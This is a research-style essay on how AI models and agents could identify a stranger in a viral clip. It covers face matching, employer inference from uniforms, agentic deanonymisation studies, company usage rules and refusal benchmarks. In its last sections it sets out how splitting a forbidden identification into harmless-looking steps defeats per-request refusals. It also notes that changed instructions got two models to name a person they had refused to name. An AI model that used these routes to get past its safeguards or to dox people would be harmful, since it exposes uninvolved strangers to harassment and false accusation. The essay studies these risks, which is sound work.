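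Untrained viewers who check either kind of software's results by eye may miss an error, especially with poor footage. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a test in which 300 untrained people judged 90% of face pairs correctly under ideal conditions. In another test, with varied poses, lighting and expressions, 60 untrained people got only 66% right.

### Where the ability lies today

Face search engines, which combine specialised algorithms with a huge collection of photos, are the main tools that can match a stranger's face. A vision-language model by itself can only compare photos that somebody has already found.

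A model might still help with a short list. In the shop example, viewers narrowed the candidates to 50 people, 49 of them wrong. If they had a photo of each, a model with an EER of 35%, like the better general models on RFW, would wrongly match about 17 people and have about a one in three chance of missing the right one. At Gemma 4's EER of 1.3%, the expected number of wrong matches is 0.6. That would be a real help, but the estimate assumes footage as clear as the LFW photos and candidates who look no more alike than random pairs of people. The 50 share a sex and a rough age, so the true number would be higher.

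General models may not remain weak at matching faces. Shahgir and colleagues found that the models' internal representations often held enough information to match an unknown face even when the models answered incorrectly. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 1,000 pairs of images of abstract squiggles and no faces, its score on unknown faces rose from 41% to 60%.

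## Tests of finding a name and an employer from context

If no commenter knows the person in the shop clip and a face search finds nothing, viewers still have the jacket, the bus and whatever people say on the recording. Such clues seldom include a full name but often include a company's name, so a stranger's employer can be the first personal fact viewers work out.

### What a uniform gives away

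Companies put their names on uniforms, vans and shopfronts so that customers can read them from a distance. A big chain's logo appears in so many captioned photos that a vision-language model has probably learned to recognize it in the same way as film stars' faces. A small firm's logo may be missing from the training data, but an agent can read the words on it and search for them.

Many employers also list their staff online, sometimes with photos, and announce promotions and awards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Profiling for Pennies* that organisations usually post such pages as publicity or as a record, that each page looks harmless by itself, and that publishers tend to be unwilling to delete them.

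A badge with a first name on it narrows the search much further if viewers also know the branch. Suppose one person in 200 has the name on the badge. A supermarket chain with 300,000 staff would employ about 1,500 of them. In a single branch with 80 staff, the chance that none of the other 79 shares the name is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{79} \approx 0.67.$$

A clip filmed inside a chain's branch may show which branch an employee works at, but if the same employee is filmed arguing on a train, viewers may learn only the name of the chain.

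### Why the logo can mislead

The company whose logo is on a jacket may not employ the person wearing it. Someone serving at a fast-food restaurant may work for a local franchise owner rather than the chain, for example, and someone in a company coat may have borrowed it from a relative.

Old staff jackets alone can greatly lower the chance that someone wearing one is a current employee. Suppose the firm in the shop example has 500 staff in the city and 100 of them leave each year. If half of the leavers keep their jackets and each jacket lasts six years, former staff own 300 jackets. If former staff wear theirs as often as current staff do, only 500 of every 800 sightings, or 63%, are of a current employee. If former staff wear theirs a fifth as often, the figure is 89%. Viewers can't tell from the clip which figure is closer to the truth.

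A model that reads the logo perfectly would make the same mistake, so a test of reading logos can't replace a test of identifying a person's employer.

### Tests of guessing an occupation

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can guess a person's occupation. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) presented the first such test on ordinary online photos, and the best model got 77.6% of all personal attributes right. A later image collection, *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), defines occupation as a person's "likely professional role", so "security guard" is a correct answer whichever company employs the guard.

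Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations for *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*. Each volunteer chose ten photos that revealed personal facts only indirectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81 out of 100 on occupation by itself and 94 as part of a system that also compared the photos with each other. When the researchers removed the comparison step, the score fell to 80. Claude also graded the answers and gave partial credit for near misses, so the scores aren't percentages of correct answers.

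Ten photos are also many more than viewers of a clip usually have. Claude's average score across all attributes dropped from 80 to 62 when it was given five photos instead of ten. A forty-second video shows one outfit in one place, so in this respect it may be closer to a single photo.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, tested models on 508 everyday videos, half of them under 26 seconds long, that 58 people had posted online. The models inferred personal attributes more accurately than people did, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question and on what the video showed. The person on screen was the main clue to facts about work, while clues to income came more from the surroundings. The researchers also found that common objects such as phones made the answers worse, even when the model cited them as important evidence, so a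 model's explanation of its answer about someone's job is a poor reason to believe that answer.

### Privacy chains

Several pictures of one person can reveal more than any one alone. In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) use "privacy chain" for a story built by collecting a model's answers about many images and joining those about the same person or object. They used about 11,000 web photos of 100 celebrities, 1,500 photos of cars and 1,451 photos of tattoos. Six open models answered questions about each picture, and a language model combined the answers into an account of what a celebrity wore, who was with them and what they were doing.

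The celebrity's name connected the information in each of these accounts. The best of the six models gave the right name in about half of its answers and the worst in about 2%. A model has no name to recall for a stranger in a viral clip, so the method would need another way to tell that two photos show the same person.

The car and tattoo examples show how unreliable these accounts can be. One account placed a silver Bentley on grass near some people and also beside the sea, but the colour and make don't establish that it was the same car. Another put a koi fish tattoo on either the person's back or their arm, which suggests that the software had merged two people. The researchers describe the results as timelines, yet in their example for a pop star, she is either holding a beer or attending an event in a red dress, with no dates or order.

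Liu, Le and Carlsson also showed that once the software had a celebrity's name, online search could add a date of birth, home address and phone number. They masked these details and left search out of their measurements, so there is no figure for how often it found the right ones. They counted revealing details in single answers rather than scoring the chains, because chains are hard to evaluate. For cars, they counted any number after a word such as "plate", although only 1.4% of the answers flagged this way had the whole number plate right. Another model, MiniCPM-V, read 87% of the plates correctly in photos that the six had flagged, so the six models' results probably understate what newer models can read.

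The study didn't test whether models could identify a person's employer. It would have been a poor test of this anyway, because the researchers had removed celebrity photos with readable text, which also removed most of the logos and badges that could identify a workplace.

### From an anonymous account to a name

The best measurements of how often agents can name someone come from tests on text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to the agent. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent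 identified between 25% and 52% of people.

People who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people who don't. The choice of people also made a large difference in tests on a set of 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single author. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists, with two more names that seemed wrong. Both samples were scientists who had discussed their research. When *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews, it traced only 53 (4.2%) to a person or a small group.

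Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43 matches (3.4%) in the same interviews. They couldn't be sure every match was right because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so they built a test with known answers. They had a model use public facts to invent an interview for each of 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and their average time per interview ranged from 41 seconds to over four minutes.

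Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, which suggests that many of these people were fairly well known. With search, the difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time, but even with the best setup, the person appeared in only 53% of interviews. A shop worker whom no web page mentions would never appear in the results.

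The models' confidence ratings helped separate correct names from wrong ones. Among the six strongest setups, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high-confidence. A careful user could therefore discard most of the wrong names by keeping only the high-confidence ones, but a crowd looking for someone to blame might post the whole list.

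Agents can also explain away evidence against a candidate. When Wen and Li replaced true details in some interviews with false ones, average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the same name, which was correct in this test. If the person in the shop clip bought the jacket second-hand, an agent that dismissed conflicting evidence in this way could keep an innocent employee on the list.

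### People who can't be found

In the Hacker News test, everyone had a public profile for the agent to find. As with a face search, a larger share of the names will be wrong if some people don't, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who can be found, $T$ the share of those whom the method names correctly, and $W$ the share for whom it names somebody else. Let $U$ be the share of unfindable people for whom it names anyone. Then the share of its names that are right is

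$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi W + (1-\pi)U}.$$

A hypothetical agent with $T = 0.6$, $W = 0.05$ and $U = 0.1$ would be right in 92% of the names it gives if everyone could be found. If only one person in ten could be found, 39% of its names would be right, and most of the people it named would be uninvolved.

An agent can compensate by not naming anyone unless it is very confident. In a test that matched older and newer halves of Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a method could still find 9% of matchable users, with 90% of its answers right, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky because the formula implies that $U$ would have to be about one in a million or less, and the researchers had only about 5,000 unmatchable users to measure $U$ on.

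### When nobody asks for a name, and when somebody has one

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents can identify people without being asked to. They gave agents an anonymised set of records and a second set with overlapping details. When the task was ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for an identification, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. However, the researchers supplied both sets, while viewers of a clip would first have to find the second set.

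In another experiment, the agent had to find its own evidence. Ko and colleagues chose 40 anonymised search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. For 10 of them, the agent produced a name that the researchers could confirm from public sources. They had picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so this success rate is a poor guide to how often the agent could name an average user. Jobs and institutions were among the details that most often led to a name.

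Chen and colleagues tested what an agent can find about someone whose name it already has. They obtained consent from 30 computer science researchers and gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation. The version based on Gemini 2.5 Pro collected an average of 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, for less than $3. About 93% of the facts were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct.

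In a second trial, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked the results about themselves and confirmed 92% of the facts. The error rate was 7%, or about seven false statements among the 96 facts per person. The researchers also started with the employer, so the experiment measures what could happen after viewers have settled on a name and a workplace.

### From text to video

A viral clip usually contains far less information than these agents had. The invented interviews in *AgentDoxx* have about 800 words of answers and begin with the person's job. Forty seconds of ordinary speech is about 100 words, and someone filmed arguing with a cashier rarely describes their career. Lermen and colleagues measured how much the amount of material matters by matching Reddit users through the films they discussed. When set so that 90% of its matches were right, their method found 3% of users who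 had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The later steps probably carry over better to video. Once someone has turned the clip into a written description with an employer, a city and a rough age, an agent can use it to search for the person, as it would a description from a forum. In the Hacker News test, the researchers removed names and personal links but left institutions in, so the agent could use an employer as one of its starting clues. Viewers of a clip have to infer the employer first, and they may be wrong if, for example, the person is wearing a borrowed work jacket.

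### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published benchmark appears to measure how often a model correctly identifies a filmed stranger's employer. The image and video tests measure whether a model can infer an occupation, and the text tests measure whether it can find a name. Nobody can therefore say reliably how often a model would identify the right employer from the jacket in the shop clip, or how often it would name the wrong company.

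Researchers could measure this without exposing anyone by paying volunteers to appear in short staged clips and privately recording each person's true employer. Each volunteer would play the same scene once in their own work jacket, once in a former employer's, once in a borrowed one and once in plain clothes. If a model names the company on the borrowed jacket as confidently as the one on the volunteer's own, it is identifying the logo rather than the wearer's employer. "Unknown" should count as a good answer when the clip doesn't contain enough evidence.

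The volunteers should also differ in how much the web holds about them. Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026), in *PII-VisBench*, sorted 200 subjects into four groups by online presence, from high to zero, and a similar split would show whether an agent invents an employer for people who have left no trace. With 200 volunteers and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.07,$$

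or seven percentage points either way.

Testing for names needs more caution than testing for employers, because a wrong name would point to a real person who never agreed to take part. In the name test, actors could wear the uniforms of invented firms, and the agent could be limited to searching a closed collection of made-up staff pages. This would miss whatever models already know about real companies, so clips showing real employers would still be needed. Researchers should keep the footage and answers private, as Wen and Li have kept their interviews private while they design a controlled service for other researchers. People with an ordinary search engine and no AI model should also try the same clips, to show how much the model adds.

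## What AI companies forbid and what their models refuse

A model that can read a jacket logo or recognise a street may still decline to do so when a user asks. This is partly because of the company's usage rules, which tell customers what they may not do and which the company can enforce by closing accounts. It is also because the company trains the model to refuse certain requests, whether or not the user has read the rules. The rules and the training don't always match, so a model may readily help with something the company forbids or refuse requests that no written rule mentions.

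### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including gathering, monitoring, profiling or distributing their "private or sensitive information" without authorisation. They also ban face recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces.

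Neither of OpenAI's face recognition bans fits the shop clip well, because a viewer who uploads one frame isn't building a database, and footage from this morning isn't real time. The bans resemble two EU prohibitions that OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists for customers. One covers databases built by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security cameras, and the other covers live identification by law enforcement. OpenAI's bans are broader, since they apply to every customer and to any face database made without consent, but they still don't cover one question about a stranger in a recording.

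The general privacy clause therefore has to provide most of the protection. It clearly covers a file containing the person's phone number, home address and medical history, but a name is a harder case. If the firm lists the person in the jacket on its public staff page, a user could argue that the name and employer are neither private nor sensitive, which is Nissenbaum's "knock-down" argument again. OpenAI separately bans harassment and intimidation, so a user who wants the name to start a pile-on breaks the rules anyway, though a merely curious user may not. The policies don't mention working out where a photo was taken or naming someone from a uniform.

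OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It commits OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which most naturally refers to users, and the person in the shop clip hasn't interacted with any AI. A more relevant passage, on mistakes, includes the example of a model that shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. OpenAI wants its models to reduce such harm by avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. The company updated the document on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do.

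The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and instructions inside an image have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. The visible notice against geolocation made o3 answer "unknown" to most location questions, but the Model Spec doesn't require a model to obey such a notice. The model may treat it as information about what the photographer wanted. OpenAI therefore doesn't promise the behaviour that people who use the notice rely on. It also concedes that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

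### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closer to describing what happens after a clip goes viral. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy. Anthropic forbids users to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It also forbids compiling dossiers for those purposes, and gives doxxing as an example. The clause applies whether the name comes from a face, a jacket or a court record.

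Whether a request breaks the rule depends on its purpose. Asking which firm uses a logo worn by someone in a video breaks it if the user wants to get that person fired, but perhaps not if the user is only curious. The model usually receives only the question, and the user may not have decided yet what to do with the answer.

Anthropic's ban on tracking people without consent applies even when the user intends no harm. It covers monitoring someone's location, biometrics, movements or online activities, including by analysing previously collected data, and lists facial recognition as an example. The ban therefore covers recorded footage, which OpenAI's ban on real-time identification does not. However, asking one question about one frame is a weak example of "tracking". A separate clause restricts building profiles from several sources for sale or disclosure, but only when the profile serves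 another prohibited use.

For developers, Anthropic's *Vision* gives a much simpler rule: Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The rule doesn't depend on the user's purpose or distinguish faces from other clues. Read literally, it would stop Claude from naming a footballer whose surname is printed on his shirt. The guide's list of limitations doesn't mention locating a photo or recognising a company's logo. It does state that Claude receives no metadata with an image, so Claude can't read a photo's location from the file.

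| Request about a clip | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name someone from the face | General privacy clause may apply; the face rules cover databases and live identification | Facial recognition banned for tracking people; Claude is meant to refuse to name anyone |
| Name someone from clothing, a badge or an event | General privacy clause may apply | Banned if meant to harass, surveil or harm; Claude is meant to refuse to name anyone |
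| Work out where it was filmed | Not mentioned | Covered only as part of locating or tracking a person |
| Build a file on the person | Banned without authorisation if the information is private or sensitive | Banned if meant to harass, surveil or harm, or if sold or disclosed for another prohibited use |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a specific rule about working out a stranger's employer or location. For location, the lack of a rule is a poor guide to what their models will do. In the DoxBench tests, GPT-5 answered 78% of location questions and Claude Opus 4 answered 16%.

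OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans deliberate attempts to bypass its restrictions without prior authorisation. These bans give the companies grounds to act against people who look for weaknesses to exploit. The bans may also be one reason the largest independent tests of refusals use open models, which anyone can download and run.

### What models do when someone asks for a name

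*GPT-4V(ision)*, OpenAI's 2023 safety report on its first widely used model that could read images, gives a refusal rate of more than 98% for requests to identify people in photos. The company tested the model with public collections of photos of celebrities and members of the US Congress, and with photos of employees to represent semi-private and private people.

A rate of 98% leaves one request in 50 with an answer, and a viral clip attracts many requests. If 50 viewers each asked about the person in the shop clip, and each had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one would succeed is

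$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The true chance would probably be lower, because a model that declines one question about a picture is likely to decline a similar one. An answer might also give the wrong name. The model might be able to identify the member of Congress but would have to guess at most employees, so a single refusal rate combines refusals that prevent exposure with those that prevent a wrong guess. The figure is also for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

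In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Barack Obama in a photo from his 2008 campaign, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL all named him. GPT-4.1 and Claude could identify him, because both named him after a change to their instructions. Given a photo of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Gemini and Qwen named both correctly and in the right order, while Mistral misidentified her as one of his former colleagues.

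None of the six models named a man who isn't famous but whose photo is easy to find online. Mistral replied that it couldn't identify people in images, although it had just named Obama. With the changed instructions, GPT-4.1 no longer refused to identify the man and replied that it didn't know who he was. In this small comparison, the refusals made a difference only for famous people. The other man was protected because the models had never learned his face, and agents that search the web could weaken that protection.

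Models also differ in how they handle requests for addresses and background information. In EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, Sherman describes asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash for someone's home address. It declined and called privacy "a core priority", but answered the next question by explaining how to find a person physically. xAI's Grok seems to have been even less restrained. In *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Harrison Dupré recalls an earlier finding by the news site Futurism that Grok would find and compile extensive information about private people. These anecdotes show that such failures happen, but estimating how often would take a larger test.

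### Refusals for famous and unknown people

*PII-VisBench*, which Shahariar and colleagues presented in July 2026, is the most detailed test of how refusals vary with a person's online presence. The researchers used 50 faces at each of four levels of online presence and asked 20 questions about each face, from eye colour to bank details, for a total of 4,000 questions. They put every question to 18 open models three times, with no instructions about privacy, and used three automatic methods to identify refusals.

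| Online presence | Whose faces | Refused | Disclosed personal details | Correct answers in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Well-known celebrities | 60.6% | 9.1% | 7 |
| Medium | Regional celebrities, academics and others | 62.4% | 8.9% | 2 |
| Low | Real people with almost no web results | 69.0% | 5.3% | 0 |
| Zero | AI-generated faces | 66.4% | 6.5% | 0 |

Shahariar and colleagues suspect that models memorise facts about famous people so thoroughly that this outweighs their safety training, which would explain why refusals are rarest for celebrities. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted refusals. One of their methods counted phrases such as "I am unable", which a model may well use when it can't tell who someone is. Some of the extra "refusals" for unknown people could therefore be failures to recognise them.

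The researchers define the disclosure rate as a share of the answers that weren't refusals, but the published rates look like shares of all questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B refused 82.4% of the 1,000 questions about the most famous group, which leaves about 176 answers. A single disclosure would be 0.57% of those answers, but the published rate is 0.30%, which would match three disclosures in 1,000 questions. The other models' rates fit the same pattern.

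If the rates do refer to all questions, the share of actual answers that disclosed something is much higher. The method that the researchers used to detect disclosures put the average refusal rate at 68% for the most famous group and 76% for real people with little online presence. The shares are then

$$\frac{9.1}{100-68} \approx 28\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5.3}{100-76} \approx 22\%.$$

On this reading, when models answered a question about an obscure person, they gave a personal detail nearly as often as when they answered one about a celebrity.

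Those details were probably invented. The researchers checked 100 of the questions at each level by hand, 53 about names and 47 about birth dates. Models answered seven questions correctly for the most famous people and none for people with little online presence. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also chose the people in this last group for having almost no web results and then used web searches to verify the answers, so they would have had trouble confirming a correct name.

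For a stranger in a viral clip, refusal therefore mainly prevents false accusations. The model LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a street address for an AI-generated face. If the face had come from the shop clip, someone might have gone to that address. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused the same question, but the researchers used these refusals as an illustration and left closed models out of the main test.

Refusal rates varied widely among the open models. InternVL3-14B refused 94% to 97% of questions, depending on the person's level of online presence, while Qwen2-7B refused only 30% to 36%. Newer models weren't reliably stricter. On questions about the most famous people, the Qwen series' refusal rate rose from 32% to 61% over two generations, while InternVL's fell from 90% to 80%. Shahariar and colleagues think the companies whose models' rates fell may have been trying to stop them from refusing harmless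 requests. Developers also can't close someone's account if that person runs the model on their own computer.

Models also refused questions about some personal details more often than others. They refused 90% of questions about social security numbers and 80% about addresses, but 40% about race and 14% about gender. For names, the refusal rate was 47% for the most famous people and 76% for real people with little online presence. The researchers didn't ask about employers or occupations.

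Refusing to give a social security number does little to protect the person in the jacket, since nobody could read one from the clip. Sex and age matter more, because in the earlier example they narrowed the firm's 500 local staff to 50. PRISM, another benchmark that Shahariar and colleagues describe, covers traits like these, including age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. It tests whether a model refuses direct questions about them, whether it reveals them implicitly, and whether it stays useful. A model could refuse the direct questions and still mention in an ordinary description that the picture shows a woman in her sixties. But preventing this would make its descriptions much worse, and viewers can see roughly how old someone is anyway.

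### Judging location requests by context

Location is harder to handle with one rule. Recognising the Eiffel Tower harms nobody, but locating a photo taken from someone's bedroom window with the same precision could help a stalker. A model that always refused to identify locations would avoid helping the stalker but would also withhold the harmless answer.

VLM-GeoPrivacyBench tests whether models can tell such cases apart. Human annotators decided how much detail each photo warranted, on three levels:

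- **A:** no location, or nothing more specific than a continent or similar region.
- **B:** a country or city.
- **C:** an exact place, such as a named site or an address.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues) used 1,198 of these photos, of which the annotators had put 485 in A, 240 in B and 473 in C. Its results, published in October 2026, cover four small open models on 243 photos held back for testing. The arrows show the change after the researchers' intervention.

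| | Too much detail | Too little detail | Right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23% → 17% | 37% → 29% | 40% → 54% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% → 31% | 9% → 11% | 47% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 41% → 28% | 21% → 18% | 39% → 54% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26% → 19% | 41% → 27% | 33% → 54% |

The unmodified models chose the right level of detail for about 40% of the test photos. A program that declined every question would have done about as well, because declining was the right response to 98 of the photos. Giving the models a written privacy policy mostly made them more cautious overall. The share of photos for which Llama gave too much detail fell from 41% to 24%, but the share for which it gave too little rose from 21% to 41%.

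The intervention, called steering, relies on the lists of numbers that a model computes internally before it starts to answer. The researchers averaged these lists for the photos at each level, which gave three points, $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$. The direction from C towards B turned out to be similar to the direction from B towards A, so a single line can run from "precise answer allowed" to "no location". If $\text{unit}$ means scaling a direction to length one, that line is

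$$a = \text{unit}\big(\text{unit}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\text{unit}(\mu_B-\mu_C)\big).$$

For a new photo with internal numbers $h$, the software subtracts the overall average $\bar h$ and calculates the photo's position on the line:

$$u = (h-\bar h)\cdot a.$$

A high $u$ means that the model should be cautious with the photo. Two cut-offs divide the values of $u$ into three ranges, A, B and C. For A, the software adds numbers to the model's internal state as it writes, to push it towards vaguer answers. For C, it pushes the model towards more detail, and for B it does nothing.

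This sorted 61.5% of photos correctly on average, compared with 44.9% when the researchers asked the model which level was appropriate. The models apparently contained useful information about a photo's sensitivity that they didn't use when answering. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level, the steered models gave too much detail for 7% to 26% of photos. The largest failure was on the most private photos. Qwen3.5-4B originally revealed too much about 83% of the photos in A, and steering only reduced this to 54%.

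Chen and colleagues also tried the method on DoxBench, the Californian photo set, after readjusting it with examples from that set. They assigned homes to A, people in public places to B and harmless scenes without people to C. The share of answers at the right level rose for all four models, but the best result was 44%. A model that always declined would have scored 64%, because 65 of the 101 test photos belonged in A. It would have been useless for every photo in C, but anyone who cares mainly about photos of homes would still choose it over the steered models.

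Assigning people in public places to B matters most for viral clips. A model that followed this standard perfectly could still name the city where the shop clip was filmed, which supplies 13 of the 33 bits needed to identify the person.

In Nissenbaum's theory, which the researchers cite, context includes who receives the information. But the researchers' system considers only what the picture shows, so a fact-checker and an abusive former partner who submit the same photo get the same answer. A company could let the model also consider what the user says, but an abuser can claim to be a fact-checker. Using only the picture at least prevents users from changing the answer by lying about their purpose.

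### What refusals cost

Refusals also block people with good reasons to ask. A sighted guest can see which friends are at the table, while a blind guest who asks a model may get only "a woman in a green dress". The blind guest is asking only for what the others already know. Under the rule in Anthropic's developer guide, Claude wouldn't name the friends even if all of them had agreed to be named.

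Helping with this doesn't require a model that can name strangers. A user could store photos of 30 friends who have consented, and specialised software could compare new faces only with those. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the chance of mistaking a stranger for one of the friends would be

$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 3\%.$$

Such a tool couldn't name the person in the shop clip unless that person was one of the 30. It also wouldn't help a blind reader who wants to know which politician appears in a news photo. That requires a model that names public figures, and in 2025 Gemini was more useful for this than ChatGPT or Claude.

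Letting a model name only public figures is a compromise that requires someone to decide who counts as one. A local councillor may be well known in one town and nowhere else, and a stranger in a viral clip can become famous against their will. The model may also give an actor's name to a shop worker who resembles the actor, an error it would avoid if it named nobody.

Journalists often need to identify people who would prefer to stay unknown. A model could speed up the matching of public records, which news organisations used to name the masked agent in Minneapolis. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules as long as it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose, but a model trained to refuse may still turn a reporter down because it can't verify who the user is. Checking users in advance could help. Anthropic offers programmes in which approved users can get adjusted safeguards,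 and the two it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants exceptions to selected partners. A large newsroom could probably pass such checks more easily than a freelancer or a volunteer fact-checker.

Refusing to identify faces can also hurt people who suspect an impostor. Suppose someone has met a supposed engineer online who is now asking for money. If the profile picture shows a little-known actor, a model that recognises the face could end the fraud by naming the actor. If the impostor has stolen a private person's photos, the model probably couldn't name that person anyway, so the user loses little when it refuses. An image search would be more useful because it might find the original account. The model could still check whether the background fits the engineer's story, for example whether a photo supposedly from Norway shows Canadian road signs. This check only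 requires identifying the country, which VLM-GeoPrivacyBench allows for photos in B but not for those in A. A photo taken inside the supposed engineer's home would probably fall into A, so the model should decline to name the country even if the view from the window proved the story false.

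## Whether refusals hold when the task is split into steps

The refusal tests described so far put one question at a time to a model, so they don't show what happens when someone splits the task into steps (decomposition). The argument that refusals can't prevent this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The safeguard checks each request by itself.
2. Each step towards identifying a stranger has common innocent uses, so the safeguard allows it.
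3. The answers to the steps can together identify the stranger.
4. Therefore the safeguard can work exactly as its designers intended and still fail to protect the stranger.

Invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model refuses to say who is in the shop clip 98% of the time, but refuses each of four smaller questions only 5% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the chance that it answers all four is

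$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81,$$

compared with 2% for the whole question. Dropping the assumption of independence changes little. The chance is 80% if no two refusals ever coincide and 95% if they always do. To bring it back down to 2%, the model would have to refuse each step about 62% of the time, and most people with an innocent question about a street sign or a jacket would get no answer.

The second and third premises don't always hold. A question about a sign looks innocent, but a model may well treat it as suspicious when a user asks whether two photos show the same woman. And if no record connects the clues to a name, no number of answers will identify anyone.

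The steps can also be split among several companies, so that no single company sees the whole task. Face search engines, chatbots and ordinary search engines do different jobs, so a person may use several of them, as the Harvard students did in their system.

### How harmless answers leak a forbidden one

Most safety tests check whether a model produced a forbidden text. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how much closer the model's answers bring someone to a forbidden conclusion. If $p_0$ is the probability that the person gives to the right conclusion before asking, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, then

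$$\text{leakage} = p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The logarithm is the number of bits gained. Multiplying by $p_1$ makes the measure small when the person is still far from certain.

Suppose the model names the city in the shop clip. For a viewer who knew nothing, $p_0$ was one in 8.3 billion and $p_1$ is one in a million, so the leakage is about 0.00001 bits. If another viewer has already narrowed the search to two people who live in different cities, the same answer raises the probability from a half to one, and the leakage is one bit. The model can't distinguish between these viewers, so a guarantee of safety has to cover the worst case.

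Glukhov and colleagues work out what such a guarantee would cost. In the simplest case, where the answers don't depend on each other, the limits on single answers add up. A company that wants to leak at most one bit over ten questions can therefore allow 0.1 bits for each. One way to stay within the limit is to leave some questions unanswered at random. If $\varepsilon$ is the limit for one answer and $L$ the most that an answer could leak, the model answers with probability

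$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right).$$

If the limit on leaked information is 0.1 bits and an answer could leak one bit at worst, the model answers one question in ten. This rate also applies to harmless questions, such as a tourist asking about a bus, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness falls to a tenth as well.

They also prove a more general limit on how much an innocent user can learn from any model with such a guarantee. The limit is loose if the innocent question has little to do with the forbidden one. In geolocation, however, a tourist and a stalker may want exactly the same fact, so a model that keeps it from the stalker may have to keep it from the tourist too.

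The researchers compare this with the history of database privacy. Sweeney's work showed that removing names from a data set didn't protect people, so later methods added random errors to the answers instead. For the shop clip, leaving the answer blank is safer than adding random errors, since a false city or employer could direct a crowd to somebody else.

The theory is hard to turn into a working safeguard because nobody can write down what every possible viewer already believes about a clip. It also only measures progress towards the right name, so an answer that convinces a crowd of the wrong name does not count as a leak.

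### What MultiPriv measured

*MultiPriv*, whose final version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to a direct measurement. It uses 40 invented people, each with a written profile and ten linked images, including faces, fingerprints, medical reports and travel records. Another 1,119 images are for simpler tests of recognising and reading private details. The benchmark covers 36 kinds of detail, from passport numbers to hobbies, and has 7,414 questions and answers in English and Chinese.

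The nine tasks range from reading a single detail to linking several in a chain. In one chained question, the model must start from a medical report, find a vehicle licence in the same patient's name, and give the address on it. The table gives the average refusal rate across models and the rate for GPT-5, averaged over the two languages.

| Task | What the model has to do | All models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
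| Direct identifiers | Recognise names, faces and the like | 4.0% | 15% |
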